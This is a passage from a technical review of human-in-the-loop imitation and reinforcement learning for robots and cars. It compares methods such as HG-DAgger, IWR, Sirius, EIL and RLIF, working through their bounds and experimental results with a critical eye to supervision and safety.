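Cai and colleagues compared the methods in MetaDrive, giving each a budget of about 2,000 steps of expert attention. AIM's policy succeeded in 82 per cent of test drives, against 58 per cent for ThriftyDAgger, 61 for HG-DAgger and 62 for PVP. A trained network played the expert, so every call got an immediate and competent response. The budget also favours robot-gated methods, because it doesn't count steps taken while no expert is watching. AIM trained for 7,700 steps, about 5,800 of them unwatched, while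 HG-DAgger and PVP trained for 2,000, all supervised. The unwatched steps harm no one in a simulator, but on a road each one would expose people to an unsupervised learner. When AIM does not call the expert in a dangerous state, it also records no correction there, so scores can only spread to that state from others in which the expert did act.

### Asking people whether the call was justified

Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, train the trigger as a second agent, in a system called AGSA. This gating agent has a value function Q_g and calls the person when

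$$Q_g(s,\text{person drives})>Q_g(s,\text{learner drives}).$$

Each time the gating agent calls the person, they drive for four steps, mark whether the call was justified, and compare this stretch of driving with their previous one. Xue and colleagues argue that such judgements are easier than deciding in real time when to step in. But the person can only judge calls the agent makes, so nobody marks the ones it misses. The agent's other source of information is a reward model fitted to the comparisons between stretches of human driving. Xue and colleagues found that this model generalises poorly to the learner's own actions, which are the ones that matter when the agent fails to call.

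At MetaDrive's usual ten steps a second, four steps last only 0.4 seconds, so a driver who was looking elsewhere has almost no time to take in the scene. However, participants could pause the simulator.

The paper includes a bound on the expected cost of safety violations while the learner and the person share control:

$$C(\pi_b)\le\min\{C(\pi_h),C(\pi_l)\}+\frac{\varepsilon_r}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

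C is the discounted total cost, π_b is the mixed policy, π_h and π_l are the person's policy and the learner's, and ε_r is the largest error of the reward model over all states and actions. Apart from the last term, this would be an excellent guarantee, since shared control would be at least as safe as the safer of the two drivers. With γ = 0.99, however, the last term is 10,000ε_r. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is only informative when ε_r is below 0.01 everywhere, including in states that no person has ever visited. (The proof that Xue and colleagues adapt gives 2ε_r, which makes the condition twice as strict.)

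The experimental evidence is more useful. College students with little or no experience of MetaDrive supervised several methods by keyboard for 20,000 steps each, while the researchers added random control delays and speed changes. The safety cost is the number of collisions and departures from the road.

| Method | Steps that involved the person | Safety cost in training | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
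| EnsembleDAgger | 17,300 | 55 | 0% |
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 17% |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% |

AGSA had about a fifth fewer violations than the two human-gated methods, PVP and RLIF, and needed much less of the person's time. Across three runs, this is fair evidence that a trigger can do better than people struggling with a laggy connection. But AGSA still had 51 violations in 20,000 steps, or one every 39 seconds at ten steps a second, so the results don't show that it is safe enough for a road.

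Participants also rated their anxiety lower with AGSA (2.0 out of 5) than with PVP (3.5) or RLIF (4.3). Xue and colleagues attribute this partly to people not being directly responsible for safety violations, but someone has to be responsible for them if the system is used outside the simulator.

### Stalled progress and danger

Some triggers serve mainly to save time. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, monitor a robot arm with an estimate V of how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1. Their risk score is

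$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\bigl[\epsilon-(V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\bigr],$$

where ε is the progress expected at each step, K is the number of recent steps considered, and γ_r gives older steps less weight. Suppose V is 0.4, ε is 0.02, K is 5 and all steps count equally. An arm that has stalled scores 0.6 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.06. An arm that gains 0.02 at every step scores zero, and it may still score zero if someone's hand is in its path, unless the estimate of V happens to react to hands.

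When the score is high enough, a recovery policy steers the arm back towards a state from which earlier attempts went well. Compared with HIL-SERL, this reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent across five real tasks and raised success from 81 to 88 per cent. If a danger goes undetected, the original policy stays in control and the human supervisor is the only remaining protection. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poor value estimate can trigger recovery too late and that people are still needed for rare or unsafe failures.

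*UniIntervene++*, the successor, learns during training whether to leave the policy in control or hand over to one of two automated helpers. People can still take over as an external safety override, but human control fell to 0.77 per cent of steps on average. Most of the remaining takeovers came early, when the untrained policy could still enter unsafe states. On the longest task, moving a ring, training lasted 131 minutes and people controlled the robot for 0.3 per cent of the steps, or about 24 seconds. These figures measure how much work the helpers save, but the paper does not report the number of harmful events. The override works only if someone stays alert throughout training, despite having almost nothing to do.

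### Inferring a safe set from interventions

Takeovers can also help define a boundary that the learner must not cross. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) uses the supervisor's *safe set*, the states that this person considers safe. The approach builds on reachability analysis, which calculates the states from which a system can still avoid a collision.

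Consider a car at speed v, a distance d from a stationary obstacle. If its brakes slow it by b metres per second every second, and braking begins after a delay τ, the car can stop in time when

$$h(s)=d-v\tau-\frac{v^2}{2b}\ge 0.$$

At 50 km/h, with τ = 1 second and b = 7, the boundary lies at 27.7 metres. If the supervisor regularly takes over at 40 metres instead, solving h = 0 for b gives 3.7, so the supervisor behaves as if the brakes were about half as strong as they are. With many takeovers at different speeds, an algorithm can look for the value of b that makes the recorded takeovers most probable. A learner that keeps to the inferred boundary will alarm its supervisor less often, although it will sometimes stay farther back than safety requires.

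The same inference is dangerous when the supervisor takes over late. Someone who takes over at 20 metres appears to believe that the car can brake at 15.8 metres per second squared, which is beyond ordinary cars. A system that accepted this boundary would learn to drive into situations where it cannot stop. The inferred boundary can make a physical limit stricter, but shouldn't replace that limit.

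Kelly and colleagues infer a simpler boundary that needs fewer assumptions about the car because it doesn't model the car's movement. They record how much the outputs of an ensemble of networks differ when the expert takes over and use those values to set a threshold. This method misses situations in which the networks produce similar but wrong outputs.

A *safety filter* enforces a boundary by changing the learner's action as little as possible:

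$$\min_a\ \lVert a-a_n\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(s')\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s),\qquad 0<\eta\le 1.$$

Here a_n is the learner's proposed action and s′ is the predicted next state. With η = 0.2 and a margin h of 10 metres, the next step must leave a margin of at least 8 metres. If h starts at zero or above and every step satisfies the condition, h never becomes negative.

That conclusion is a theorem, but it depends on several assumptions. The prediction of s′ must be accurate or have a known maximum error. On ice, for example, b might be only 2, which increases the braking distance at 50 km/h from 14 to 48 metres. Every permitted state must also have an action that satisfies the condition, and this assumption fails when another car cuts in and d drops suddenly. The sensors must measure d and v correctly. Finally, the inferred set must lie inside the truly safe one. Interventions alone cannot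 establish this, because the supervisor may not have taken over in an unsafe state that they misjudged or didn't notice.

The 2025 tests of AIM and the 2026 tests of *UniIntervene* and *UniIntervene++* do not show whether these assumptions hold in practice, because all three systems use learned triggers without an enforced safe set. A learned boundary can also fail as the first Road Runner Blocker did, because the policy keeps changing during training and can reach states unlike any in which the supervisor had a chance to intervene.

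## Copying the corrections

The simplest way to learn from takeovers is to treat every correction as another example to imitate. An engineer trains a policy on demonstrations, runs it under supervision, adds what the supervisor did during takeovers to the data, and trains again. Each round of training is ordinary supervised learning, with no reward or value function.

### From demonstrations to corrections

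*Behaviour cloning* is the training step by itself. Given a data set D of states s and the actions a that an expert took in them, it looks for the policy parameters θ that make those actions most probable:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

If the policy outputs a single action instead of probabilities, training usually minimises the squared distance between that action and the expert's. The data contain only demonstrations, so distribution shift remains a problem.

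DAgger adds expert labels to the training data for the states that the learner itself reaches. At each step, it executes the expert's action with probability β and the learner's action otherwise. The expert labels every step, whoever is in control, and DAgger trains only on those labels. In the first round β is usually 1, so that round just records demonstrations. Ross and colleagues report that setting β to 0 from the second round on often works best.

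This is a lot of work for a person. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a 30-second robot task with 20 control steps a second needs 600 labels per attempt. The person also has to guess the right movement without feeling its effect. When experts label during the run instead, their labels may get worse as the car responds to them less. Kelly and colleagues started β at 0.85 and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round, so by the fifth round the car obeyed the expert at only 44 per cent of steps. DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds, possibly for this reason.

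HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues' alternative, records the person's actions only while the person is in control, adds them to the demonstrations, and discards everything the policy did by itself. They began with 10,000 expert labels and planned five more rounds of 2,000, but the last round collected fewer because the policy needed so little help by then. In tests on a real car, with about a kilometre of driving per method, the behaviour-cloned policy left the road six times and hit one simulated obstacle. The DAgger policy left the road once and hit one simulated obstacle, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They warn that the sample is too small to carry much statistical weight and treat the result as a reason for further testing.

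### What to do with the policy's own actions

Mandlekar and colleagues argue against discarding the policy's own steps, even though nobody has certified them as correct. A policy retrained without these steps can change its behaviour where it was doing well, and then fail in new ways that the corrections don't address. If it keeps roughly to its old path, it will at least reach the places where a person has shown it what to do.

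Their method, *Intervention Weighted Regression* (IWR), keeps both kinds of data and draws equal numbers of examples from each during training. For a policy that outputs a single action, this minimises

$$\lVert\pi_\theta(s_I)-a_I\rVert^2+\lVert\pi_\theta(s_R)-a_R\rVert^2,$$

where (s_I, a_I) comes from the corrections and (s_R, a_R) from the remaining data. If corrections make up a tenth of the steps, each one counts nine times as much as any other step. The reasoning is that robot tasks have bottlenecks, such as lining up a coffee pod with its holder, where a small error ruins the attempt. People tend to take over at a bottleneck and hand back after it, so the timing of takeovers indicates which steps deserve extra weight.

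Mandlekar and colleagues also derive the weighting from a more general objective, in which the person improves the data and training improves the policy in turn. The derivation assumes people intervene in a way that optimises this objective, so it explains the design but doesn't guarantee the result.

They tested IWR on two simulated tasks. People watched a video stream and moved a smartphone to control the arm. One operator supervised the task of threading a rod through a ring, and three supervised the coffee task. Every method received a similar amount of human control.

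| Training data | Threading success | Coffee success |
|---|---|---|
| Initial 30 demonstrations | 58% | 52% |
| More full demonstrations | 77% | 65% |
| HG-DAgger | 75% | 70% |
| IWR | 87% | 88% |

On threading, HG-DAgger did about as well as extra demonstrations, so takeovers were not automatically a better use of a person's time. Mandlekar and colleagues then retrained on HG-DAgger's recordings with IWR's weighting, and success rose from 75 to 87 per cent on threading and from 70 to 86 per cent on coffee. The recordings were the same, so the gain came from how the algorithm used them. The absolute figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best result from several saved versions of a policy.

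Another test compared three rounds of corrections, with retraining between them, to a single large round in which the operator supervised only the initial policy. With the single round, threading success was about the same, but coffee success was about 7 per cent lower. The coffee task has more bottlenecks, so one policy may not make enough different mistakes for a person to correct.

IWR has an obvious weakness, which is that the policy's own steps include the mistakes that led to each takeover. Training on them teaches the policy to repeat those mistakes. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, address this with a system called Sirius. They found that their operator took about two seconds to react, or 15 robot actions, and put the 15 actions before every takeover into a separate class with a weight of zero. Corrections make up half of the training mixture,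 as in IWR. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and the rest of the robot's steps fill what remains. The weight of an example in class c is

$$w(c)=\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)},$$

the class's intended share of the training mixture divided by its actual share of the data.

Suppose the data are 10 per cent demonstrations, 20 per cent corrections, 5 per cent steps just before a takeover and 65 per cent other robot steps. The methods then weight each example as follows, with weights scaled to average 1.

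| Method | Demonstrations | Corrections | Just before a takeover | Other robot steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 |
| IWR | 0.63 | 2.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Sirius | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0 | 0.62 |

Liu and colleagues report that Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8 per cent in simulation and by 27 per cent on real robots, where the tasks were inserting gears and packing coffee pods. On the simulated tasks, success fell when they removed the special treatment of any one class, or when corrections made up much more or much less than half the mixture. The real-robot evidence is weaker than the 27 per cent figure suggests, because it comes from one training run per method, 32 test attempts per task and a single operator for each task. The 15-step window may therefore suit only that operator's reactions.

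One of their side experiments suggests that attempts with more interventions are more useful for training. They limited the memory to 500 attempts, about 15 per cent of what they had collected for one task, by throwing out the attempts with the fewest interventions. The policy did at least as well as with the full data and learned twice as fast. Throwing out the attempts with the most interventions had the opposite effect.

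*ARMADA* (2025) presents a system that lets one person oversee several robots, and compares it with Sirius by how quickly the need for human help declines. Over three evaluation rounds, ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points and Sirius's fell by 8.8. Part of ARMADA's larger fall reflects a higher starting point, because it rewinds the robot after a failure and so needed more human intervention than Sirius in the first round.

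### How small errors add up

The case for collecting data while the learner acts rests on a calculation about *compounding error*. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states an expert visits. A run lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the policy stays on the expert's path. After that it may be somewhere the data do not cover, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. The probability that it has left the path by step t is at most tε, so

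$$\text{extra cost}\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}t\,\varepsilon=\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon\le T^2\varepsilon.$$

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the final expression comes to 100 and the sum before it to 50. An exact calculation with independent errors gives 48. About 9.5 per cent of runs contain a mistake, and these runs lose about half their steps on average. Doubling the run length raises the expected loss to 187 steps, almost four times as much, because mistakes become more likely and each affects more steps on average.

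For a policy trained with DAgger, Ross and colleagues measure ε in the states that the policy itself visits. Their proof compares the learner with a series of hybrids, in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the run. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the learner makes a mistake at that step. If one mistake followed by expert control never adds more than u to the cost, then

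$$\text{extra cost}\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\,\varepsilon=uT\varepsilon.$$

With the same ε and T, and a mistake that costs five steps to put right, this gives 0.5. Doubling the run doubles it.

The size of u depends on the *recovery condition*. It is small if the expert can get back to a normal state within a few steps, as a driver can after drifting towards the edge of a wide lane. If there is a cliff beyond the edge, one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, so u is about 1,000 and the bound is 100 again. DAgger's advantage is therefore greatest where mistakes are easy to correct, which is also where training on live mistakes is least dangerous.

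Using ε = 0.0001 in both formulas also favours DAgger, because the learner's own states are more varied than the expert's and probably harder to handle. If the error rate on those states were 0.01, the bound with u = 5 would be 50, about what plain copying loses in the example. DAgger's guarantee also depends on how well the best policy can fit all the states collected, requires enough rounds of training, and adds a small constant.

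The theorem applies when an expert labels every state the learner visits, so it does not cover takeovers. HG-DAgger has no labels for the stretches that the policy drives alone, so its data don't measure the policy's error there. Once the person takes over, the person's actions determine which states come next. Kelly and colleagues offer no equivalent proof for HG-DAgger.

### When plain copying is enough

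For more than a decade the quadratic bound served as a standard argument for DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it gives too gloomy a picture of what demonstrations can teach. They study behaviour cloning with the *log-loss*, the formula at the start of this section. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state, the cloned policy's shortfall in total reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

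$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here n is the number of complete demonstrations, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length of the run does not appear in the formula. If only success at the end earns a reward, R is 1 however long the run lasts. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals the length, and a run twice as long needs twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many.

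This is consistent with the earlier calculation, which worked out how much harm a given per-step error could do. The older analysis bounded the error per step and multiplied by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues directly bound the chance that a policy trained on n complete runs departs from the expert anywhere in a run. They find that this chance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, with no extra factor for the length of the run.

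They also prove that no interactive method can improve on this in general. Their counterexample has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and the limit holds even when the expert labels every state and mistakes are easy to repair. DAgger can still help if the policy uses a separate rule for each time step, but almost all practical systems use one network for every step.

This result has limits for a supervised car or robot. It requires the candidate policies to include the expert's, and they don't when the person reacts to something the sensors miss. People also vary their actions, and the number of demonstrations needed to learn from such an expert can again grow with the square of the task's length when every step earns a reward. Foster and colleagues say that interaction probably has practical benefits that their assumptions leave out.

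The result also depends on how effort is measured. Foster and colleagues count complete runs, but neighbouring states in a run resemble one another, so 1,000 labels from one drive are much less informative than 1,000 from different drives. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Yichen Li and Chicheng Zhang (2025) count labelled states instead, and prove that a version of DAgger which requests one label per round can beat behaviour cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. That fits an expert who answers occasional queries, but a supervisor who has to watch a whole drive to correct a few seconds of it benefits much less.

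### Steering is harder to copy than a choice of button

Foster and colleagues' bound requires the policy to reproduce the expert's choices exactly most of the time. A policy can do this when choosing between a few buttons, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a network will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some such problems the error grows exponentially with the length of the run.

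If a deviation grows by 1 per cent per step, it is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps. A car that starts a tenth of a millimetre off its line would end up about two metres off. The 1 per cent is invented, but small growth rates like this make long runs dangerous.

The theorem applies even to systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert behaves smoothly and predictably. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using its demonstrations. Each has an expert whose actions keep that system steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would imitate either expert poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates well enough destabilises one of the two systems. In a simulation of such a system, every learned policy eventually did worse than random inputs and worse than no input at all.

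Changing the training algorithm does not help if it still learns only from demonstrations and produces a policy of this simple kind. Simchowitz and colleagues got better results by changing the policy, using either *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, or diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. Spreading the demonstrations over a wider range of states also avoids the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both action chunking and this broader data collection. However, if disturbances grow by themselves, as in balancing a pole, any method that learns only from demonstrations will have exponential error in the worst case.

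These theorems describe worst cases. Foster and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker, which has continuous actions, and saw no loss as they lengthened the run. The theorems also assume learning without any interaction. Takeovers supply data from outside the expert's usual path, so it is reasonable to expect them to help, but Simchowitz and colleagues do not show that the few states in which people take over are spread widely enough.

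Among recent theory papers, *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) comes closest to actual supervision, although it analyses emergency stops rather than corrections. It proves that a policy that minimises stops, with a penalty for straying from its starting policy, triggers no more stops than the starting policy did, and fewer if the starting policy left room for improvement. The guarantee covers only how often people intervene, and a policy can avoid interventions without completing its task.

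There is still no theorem for HG-DAgger, IWR or Sirius. DAgger's bounds can't be applied directly because they assume labelled states, and takeovers leave most states unlabelled. The timing of a takeover also reflects a judgement about danger or progress, which is information DAgger doesn't account for.

### Learning to recover without learning to avoid

Because of the missing labels, a policy can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to avoid it. Suppose a car drifts towards the verge every hundred metres or so, and each time the driver takes over near the edge and steers back. HG-DAgger records the steering near the edge but nothing from the drift. After retraining, the car may still drift but now turn back by itself, so it weaves down the road even if its imitation error on the recorded corrections is zero.

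The original DAgger would do better here because the expert would also have labelled the states where the drift began. In their rally-car example, Spencer and colleagues want the learner to learn both how to recover and that the middle of the track is a better place to be.

Suppose, for illustration, that a policy gets into trouble on 1 per cent of steps and recovers unaided 80 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 steps, it gets into trouble ten times and has two accidents on average. If copying corrections raises its recovery rate to 98 per cent, it still gets into trouble ten times but averages only 0.2 accidents. A policy that keeps the original recovery rate but gets into trouble a tenth as often also averages 0.2 accidents, and it gets into trouble only once. A passenger would prefer the second policy, even though the accident rates are equal. The policy that copies corrections also depends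 much more on its recoveries continuing to work when the road is wet.

IWR can make the problem worse because it trains the policy to repeat the drift. Sirius avoids this by giving the drift a weight of zero, but that only removes the bad example. The policy gets no signal that the action was wrong, and what it does in those states depends on how the network generalises from other data. Demonstrations help if they show good driving in nearly the same states.

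Copying also makes the supervisor's skill the target. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that corrections had lower value than a trained expert's actions. They add that strict copying can leave a policy with a conflict between the supervisor's strategy and its own. They therefore use corrections to guide exploration, while a task reward determines what the policy finally learns.

### Corrections in surgery

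The robot in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) performs part of a gallbladder removal, a sequence of 17 tasks that includes clipping and cutting the duct and artery. It learned by imitation and uses two policies. The upper policy monitors the operation and issues instructions in ordinary language that either name the next task or correct an error, for instance by shifting one arm. The lower policy turns the current instruction into movements. The robot completed the procedure without human intervention on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which had appeared in its training data.

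The gallbladders had been removed from the body, so the robot did not have to cope with bleeding or breathing. All eight trials succeeded, but with so few trials the failure rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Kim and colleagues credit the two-level design with better recovery from the imperfect positions that inevitably occur during an operation. This helps when the gripper has missed its hold and can try again, but a cut in the wrong duct is closer to the cliff in the DAgger calculation, where no later correction can make up for the error.

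## Learning from the fact that someone intervened

A learner can use both the moment a supervisor takes over and a long stretch without a takeover as evidence. In 2020, Spencer and colleagues built an algorithm that learns from both, as well as from the supervisor's corrections, so that a car can learn to avoid trouble as well as get out of it.

### Expert Intervention Learning

The algorithm, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that the supervisor takes over as soon as the car's behaviour is no longer good enough. Until then they leave it alone, even if they would have driven differently.

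EIL learns a score Q(s,a), and the car picks the action with the lowest score, so a high score is bad here. The supervisor's behaviour puts constraints on the score:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a)&\le B &&\text{while the supervisor leaves the car alone,}\\
Q(s,a)&>B &&\text{for the last steps before a takeover,}\\
Q(s,a)&<Q(s,a')\ \text{for every }a'\ne a &&\text{for each action }a\text{ in a correction.}
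\end{aligned}$$

B is a fixed threshold, which Spencer and colleagues set to zero. Suppose a car drives by itself for 60 steps, and then the supervisor takes over and steers for 10. If EIL labels the last 15 steps before the takeover as bad, it labels the first 45 as good enough and the supervisor's 10 as actions to copy. HG-DAgger would keep only the supervisor's 10 steps.

Training minimises the sum of three penalties, one for each type of constraint: max(0, Q(s,a) − B), max(0, B − Q(s,a)), and the sum of max(0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)) over the alternatives a′. A weight λ sets how much the third penalty, which is for copying the corrections, counts relative to the other two.

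Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL), an extended version of the paper, that Q is not an ordinary value function, because it doesn't have to agree with any estimate of what follows an action. No update links a takeover back to the earlier action that caused it, so an engineer has to decide how many steps before a takeover to label as bad. The team chose 15 because their car plans 15 steps ahead, or about 3 metres. If a car skids because it entered a bend too fast 30 steps earlier, EIL with this window labels the entry as good enough.

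The theory extends DAgger's argument to interventions. After N rounds of driving and retraining, at least one of the policies produced so far satisfies

$$\text{expected penalty in the states it visits}\le\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N.$$

Here ε_N is the average penalty of the best single policy in hindsight, and γ_N is the learner's average regret, which shrinks towards zero over the rounds. The expert doesn't have to label every state, and a version of the result holds even if the supervisor has only an emergency stop. For a learner trained on corrections alone, the same argument bounds its error in copying recoveries, but not how often it needs them. Spencer and colleagues give a counterexample in which such a learner is arbitrarily bad at avoiding interventions.

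The guarantee applies to the penalties, not the constraints, so it is weaker than it looks. A score that equals B everywhere makes all three penalties zero, even though it doesn't distinguish between actions. Requiring the scores to differ by some minimum margin would rule this out. The proof also assumes that the penalties are convex, which is generally not true with neural networks.

### A small car and a sharp corner

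Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a physical one-tenth-scale car. At each step the car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, using a weighted sum of four features: whether the manoeuvre crosses a boundary, how sharply it curves, how near it comes to an obstacle and how far it strays from a reference path. EIL learned only the weights and a constant. The engineers had already chosen the features, which is a good part of the work of writing a reward.

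A human expert supervised the car through a sharp right turn. Each method had 24 rounds of 70 steps, and the researchers noted when the car began to make the turn consistently without a collision. They measured jerkiness by adding up how fast the steering angle changed.

| Driver | Expert steps needed | Total steps needed | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | not reached in 1,680 | not reached in 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
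| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

On the real car, EIL's final policy was 38 per cent less jerky than HG-DAgger's, which wove from side to side, as one would expect of a policy that has mostly seen recoveries. But EIL needed twice as many steps in total and about 40 per cent more steps from the expert. This contradicts Spencer and colleagues' claim that the real car corroborated their simulation results, in which EIL needed the fewest total steps and the fewest expert steps. EIL's benefit on the real car was smoother driving, measured with one expert at one corner.

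The simulated experiments also varied how readily the expert stepped in, and a moderate threshold worked best. An expert who steps in too readily keeps the car from reaching the states it needs to learn about, and one who rarely steps in gives it hardly any feedback.

Both experiments used consistent experts. The human had trained to intervene at about the same level of danger everywhere. For the 2021 paper, Spencer and colleagues added a racing game in which a neural network served as the expert and often gave very different scores to states that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but both then plateaued, which the researchers attribute to the expert's inconsistency. They expect a novice supervisor to have a similar effect.

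### A reward of −1 for each intervention

RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to learn which earlier actions lead to interventions. The last step before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. With γ = 0.99, an action that makes an intervention inevitable 30 steps later has a value of about −0.74, while one that never leads to an intervention has a value of 0. A driving policy can therefore learn to slow down before a bend, even if the supervisor intervened only when the car skidded. Steps under human control also get 0 and go into the training data, but the policy doesn't have to copy them.

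Luo and colleagues model the supervisor with the threshold rule described earlier, but allow for someone who judges actions better than they perform them. The supervisor compares their own action with the learner's using the value function of a reference policy, which may be better than the supervisor's own policy. If the supervisor's action is better by more than δ under this value function, the supervisor intervenes with probability β, and otherwise with probability 1 − β.

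A passenger who can't drive well can often still tell that a driver is going too fast. Similarly, RLIF only requires the supervisor to intervene more often after bad actions than after acceptable ones, so β must exceed 0.5. The simulations used β = 0.95, meaning these supervisors also intervened on 5 per cent of acceptable steps.

For a policy that fully optimises the intervention reward, Luo and colleagues prove that

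$$V^*-V\le\min\{V^*-V_{\text{ref}},\;V^*-V_{\text{exp}}\}+\frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

V is the learned policy's value under the true, unknown reward, which lies between 0 and 1 at each step. V\* is the best possible value, V_exp is the value of the supervisor's own policy, and V_ref is the value of the reference policy, on which the supervisor's judgement is based. ε is the larger of the rates at which the learned policy's actions differ from the supervisor's and from the reference policy's. The corresponding bound for DAgger has V\* − V_exp in place of the minimum.

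Suppose the best policy is worth 90, the reference policy 85 and the supervisor's policy 78. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the last term is 5. RLIF's policy can then fall short of the best by at most 5 + 5 = 10, and DAgger's by at most 12 + 5 = 17. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but a smaller maximum shortfall doesn't show that RLIF's actual shortfall is smaller.

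The theorem also assumes that the supervisor's own policy is among those that best avoid interventions, which limits how bad the supervisor can be. The theorem must therefore hold for the supervisor's policy too, so that policy can fall short of the reference policy by at most δ/(1 − γ), or 10 in this example. A larger δ would allow for a worse supervisor, but it would also increase the last term of the bound. With δ = 3, that term is 300ε, and since no policy can be worth more than 100, the bound is uninformative once ε reaches a third. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the experiments' reported result that a very poor driver can train a very good policy.

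### Poor drivers with good judgement

The three main simulated tasks were turning a pen with a robot hand, moving a two-legged walker forward, and moving a one-legged hopper forward. The table shows the results with the weakest expert in each task. A score of 100 means succeeding every time in the pen task and matching the return of a good reference policy in the other two.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, value-based timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | Copying the starting demonstrations |
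|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

When interventions were timed based on value, RLIF far outperformed the expert that intervened. HG-DAgger did worse than copying the demonstrations alone, so a weak expert's corrections appear to have hurt performance.

RLIF also started with 10 to 50 demonstrations from high-quality data sets, and a strong policy's value function determined when the expert intervened. Luo and colleagues tested the effect of that value function on the walker. When they kept the weak expert but timed its interventions with a mediocre policy's value function, the score fell from 103 to 67. With a poor policy's value function, it fell to 34. So these results apply to supervisors who are poor at the task themselves but good at judging when to intervene.

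The random-timing results suggest that the demonstrations mattered too. Randomly timed interventions carry no information about mistakes, yet the hopper still scored 75. This is probably because the demonstrations and the expert's own steps all earned 0, so a learner that avoids −1 comes to prefer behaviour that resembles them. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also made a large difference. Luo and colleagues used RLPD, which is designed to combine old data with new experience. With IQL instead, the hopper's average score across all experts fell from 109 to 27.

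RLIF also worked with a human operator and a real robot arm. Starting from five mediocre demonstrations, the arm learned from camera images to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded in all 20 test attempts after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets. With so few attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. On a second task, unfolding a cloth, the arm succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts after seven rounds. Other teams have had less success with RLIF, including the one that tried it on a USB plug.

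### Many policies draw no interventions

A car that never leaves its parking space gives the supervisor no reason to take over, so it earns the highest possible total under RLIF's reward. Pronovost and colleagues object more generally that RLIF relies on interventions being informative enough to single out the right behaviour, an assumption that its users rarely state and that often fails.

Their analysis describes a policy by where it spends its time. The *state-action visitation* of a policy π is

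$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

This is the share of time the policy spends taking action a in state s, with early steps counting more than late ones. The shares add up to 1.

Not every set of shares is possible, because a car can't spend time in a state without getting there. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and T(s|s′,a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s, then the shares must satisfy

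$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}T(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a')$$

for every state. These equations are linear, and no share can be negative. The points that satisfy such conditions form a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a cube, usually with many more dimensions. Every point in it corresponds to some policy, provided that policies may choose actions at random.

Let φ(s,a) be the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the system takes action a in state s. A policy's intervention rate is then

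$$\mathcal I(d)=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\varphi(s,a),$$

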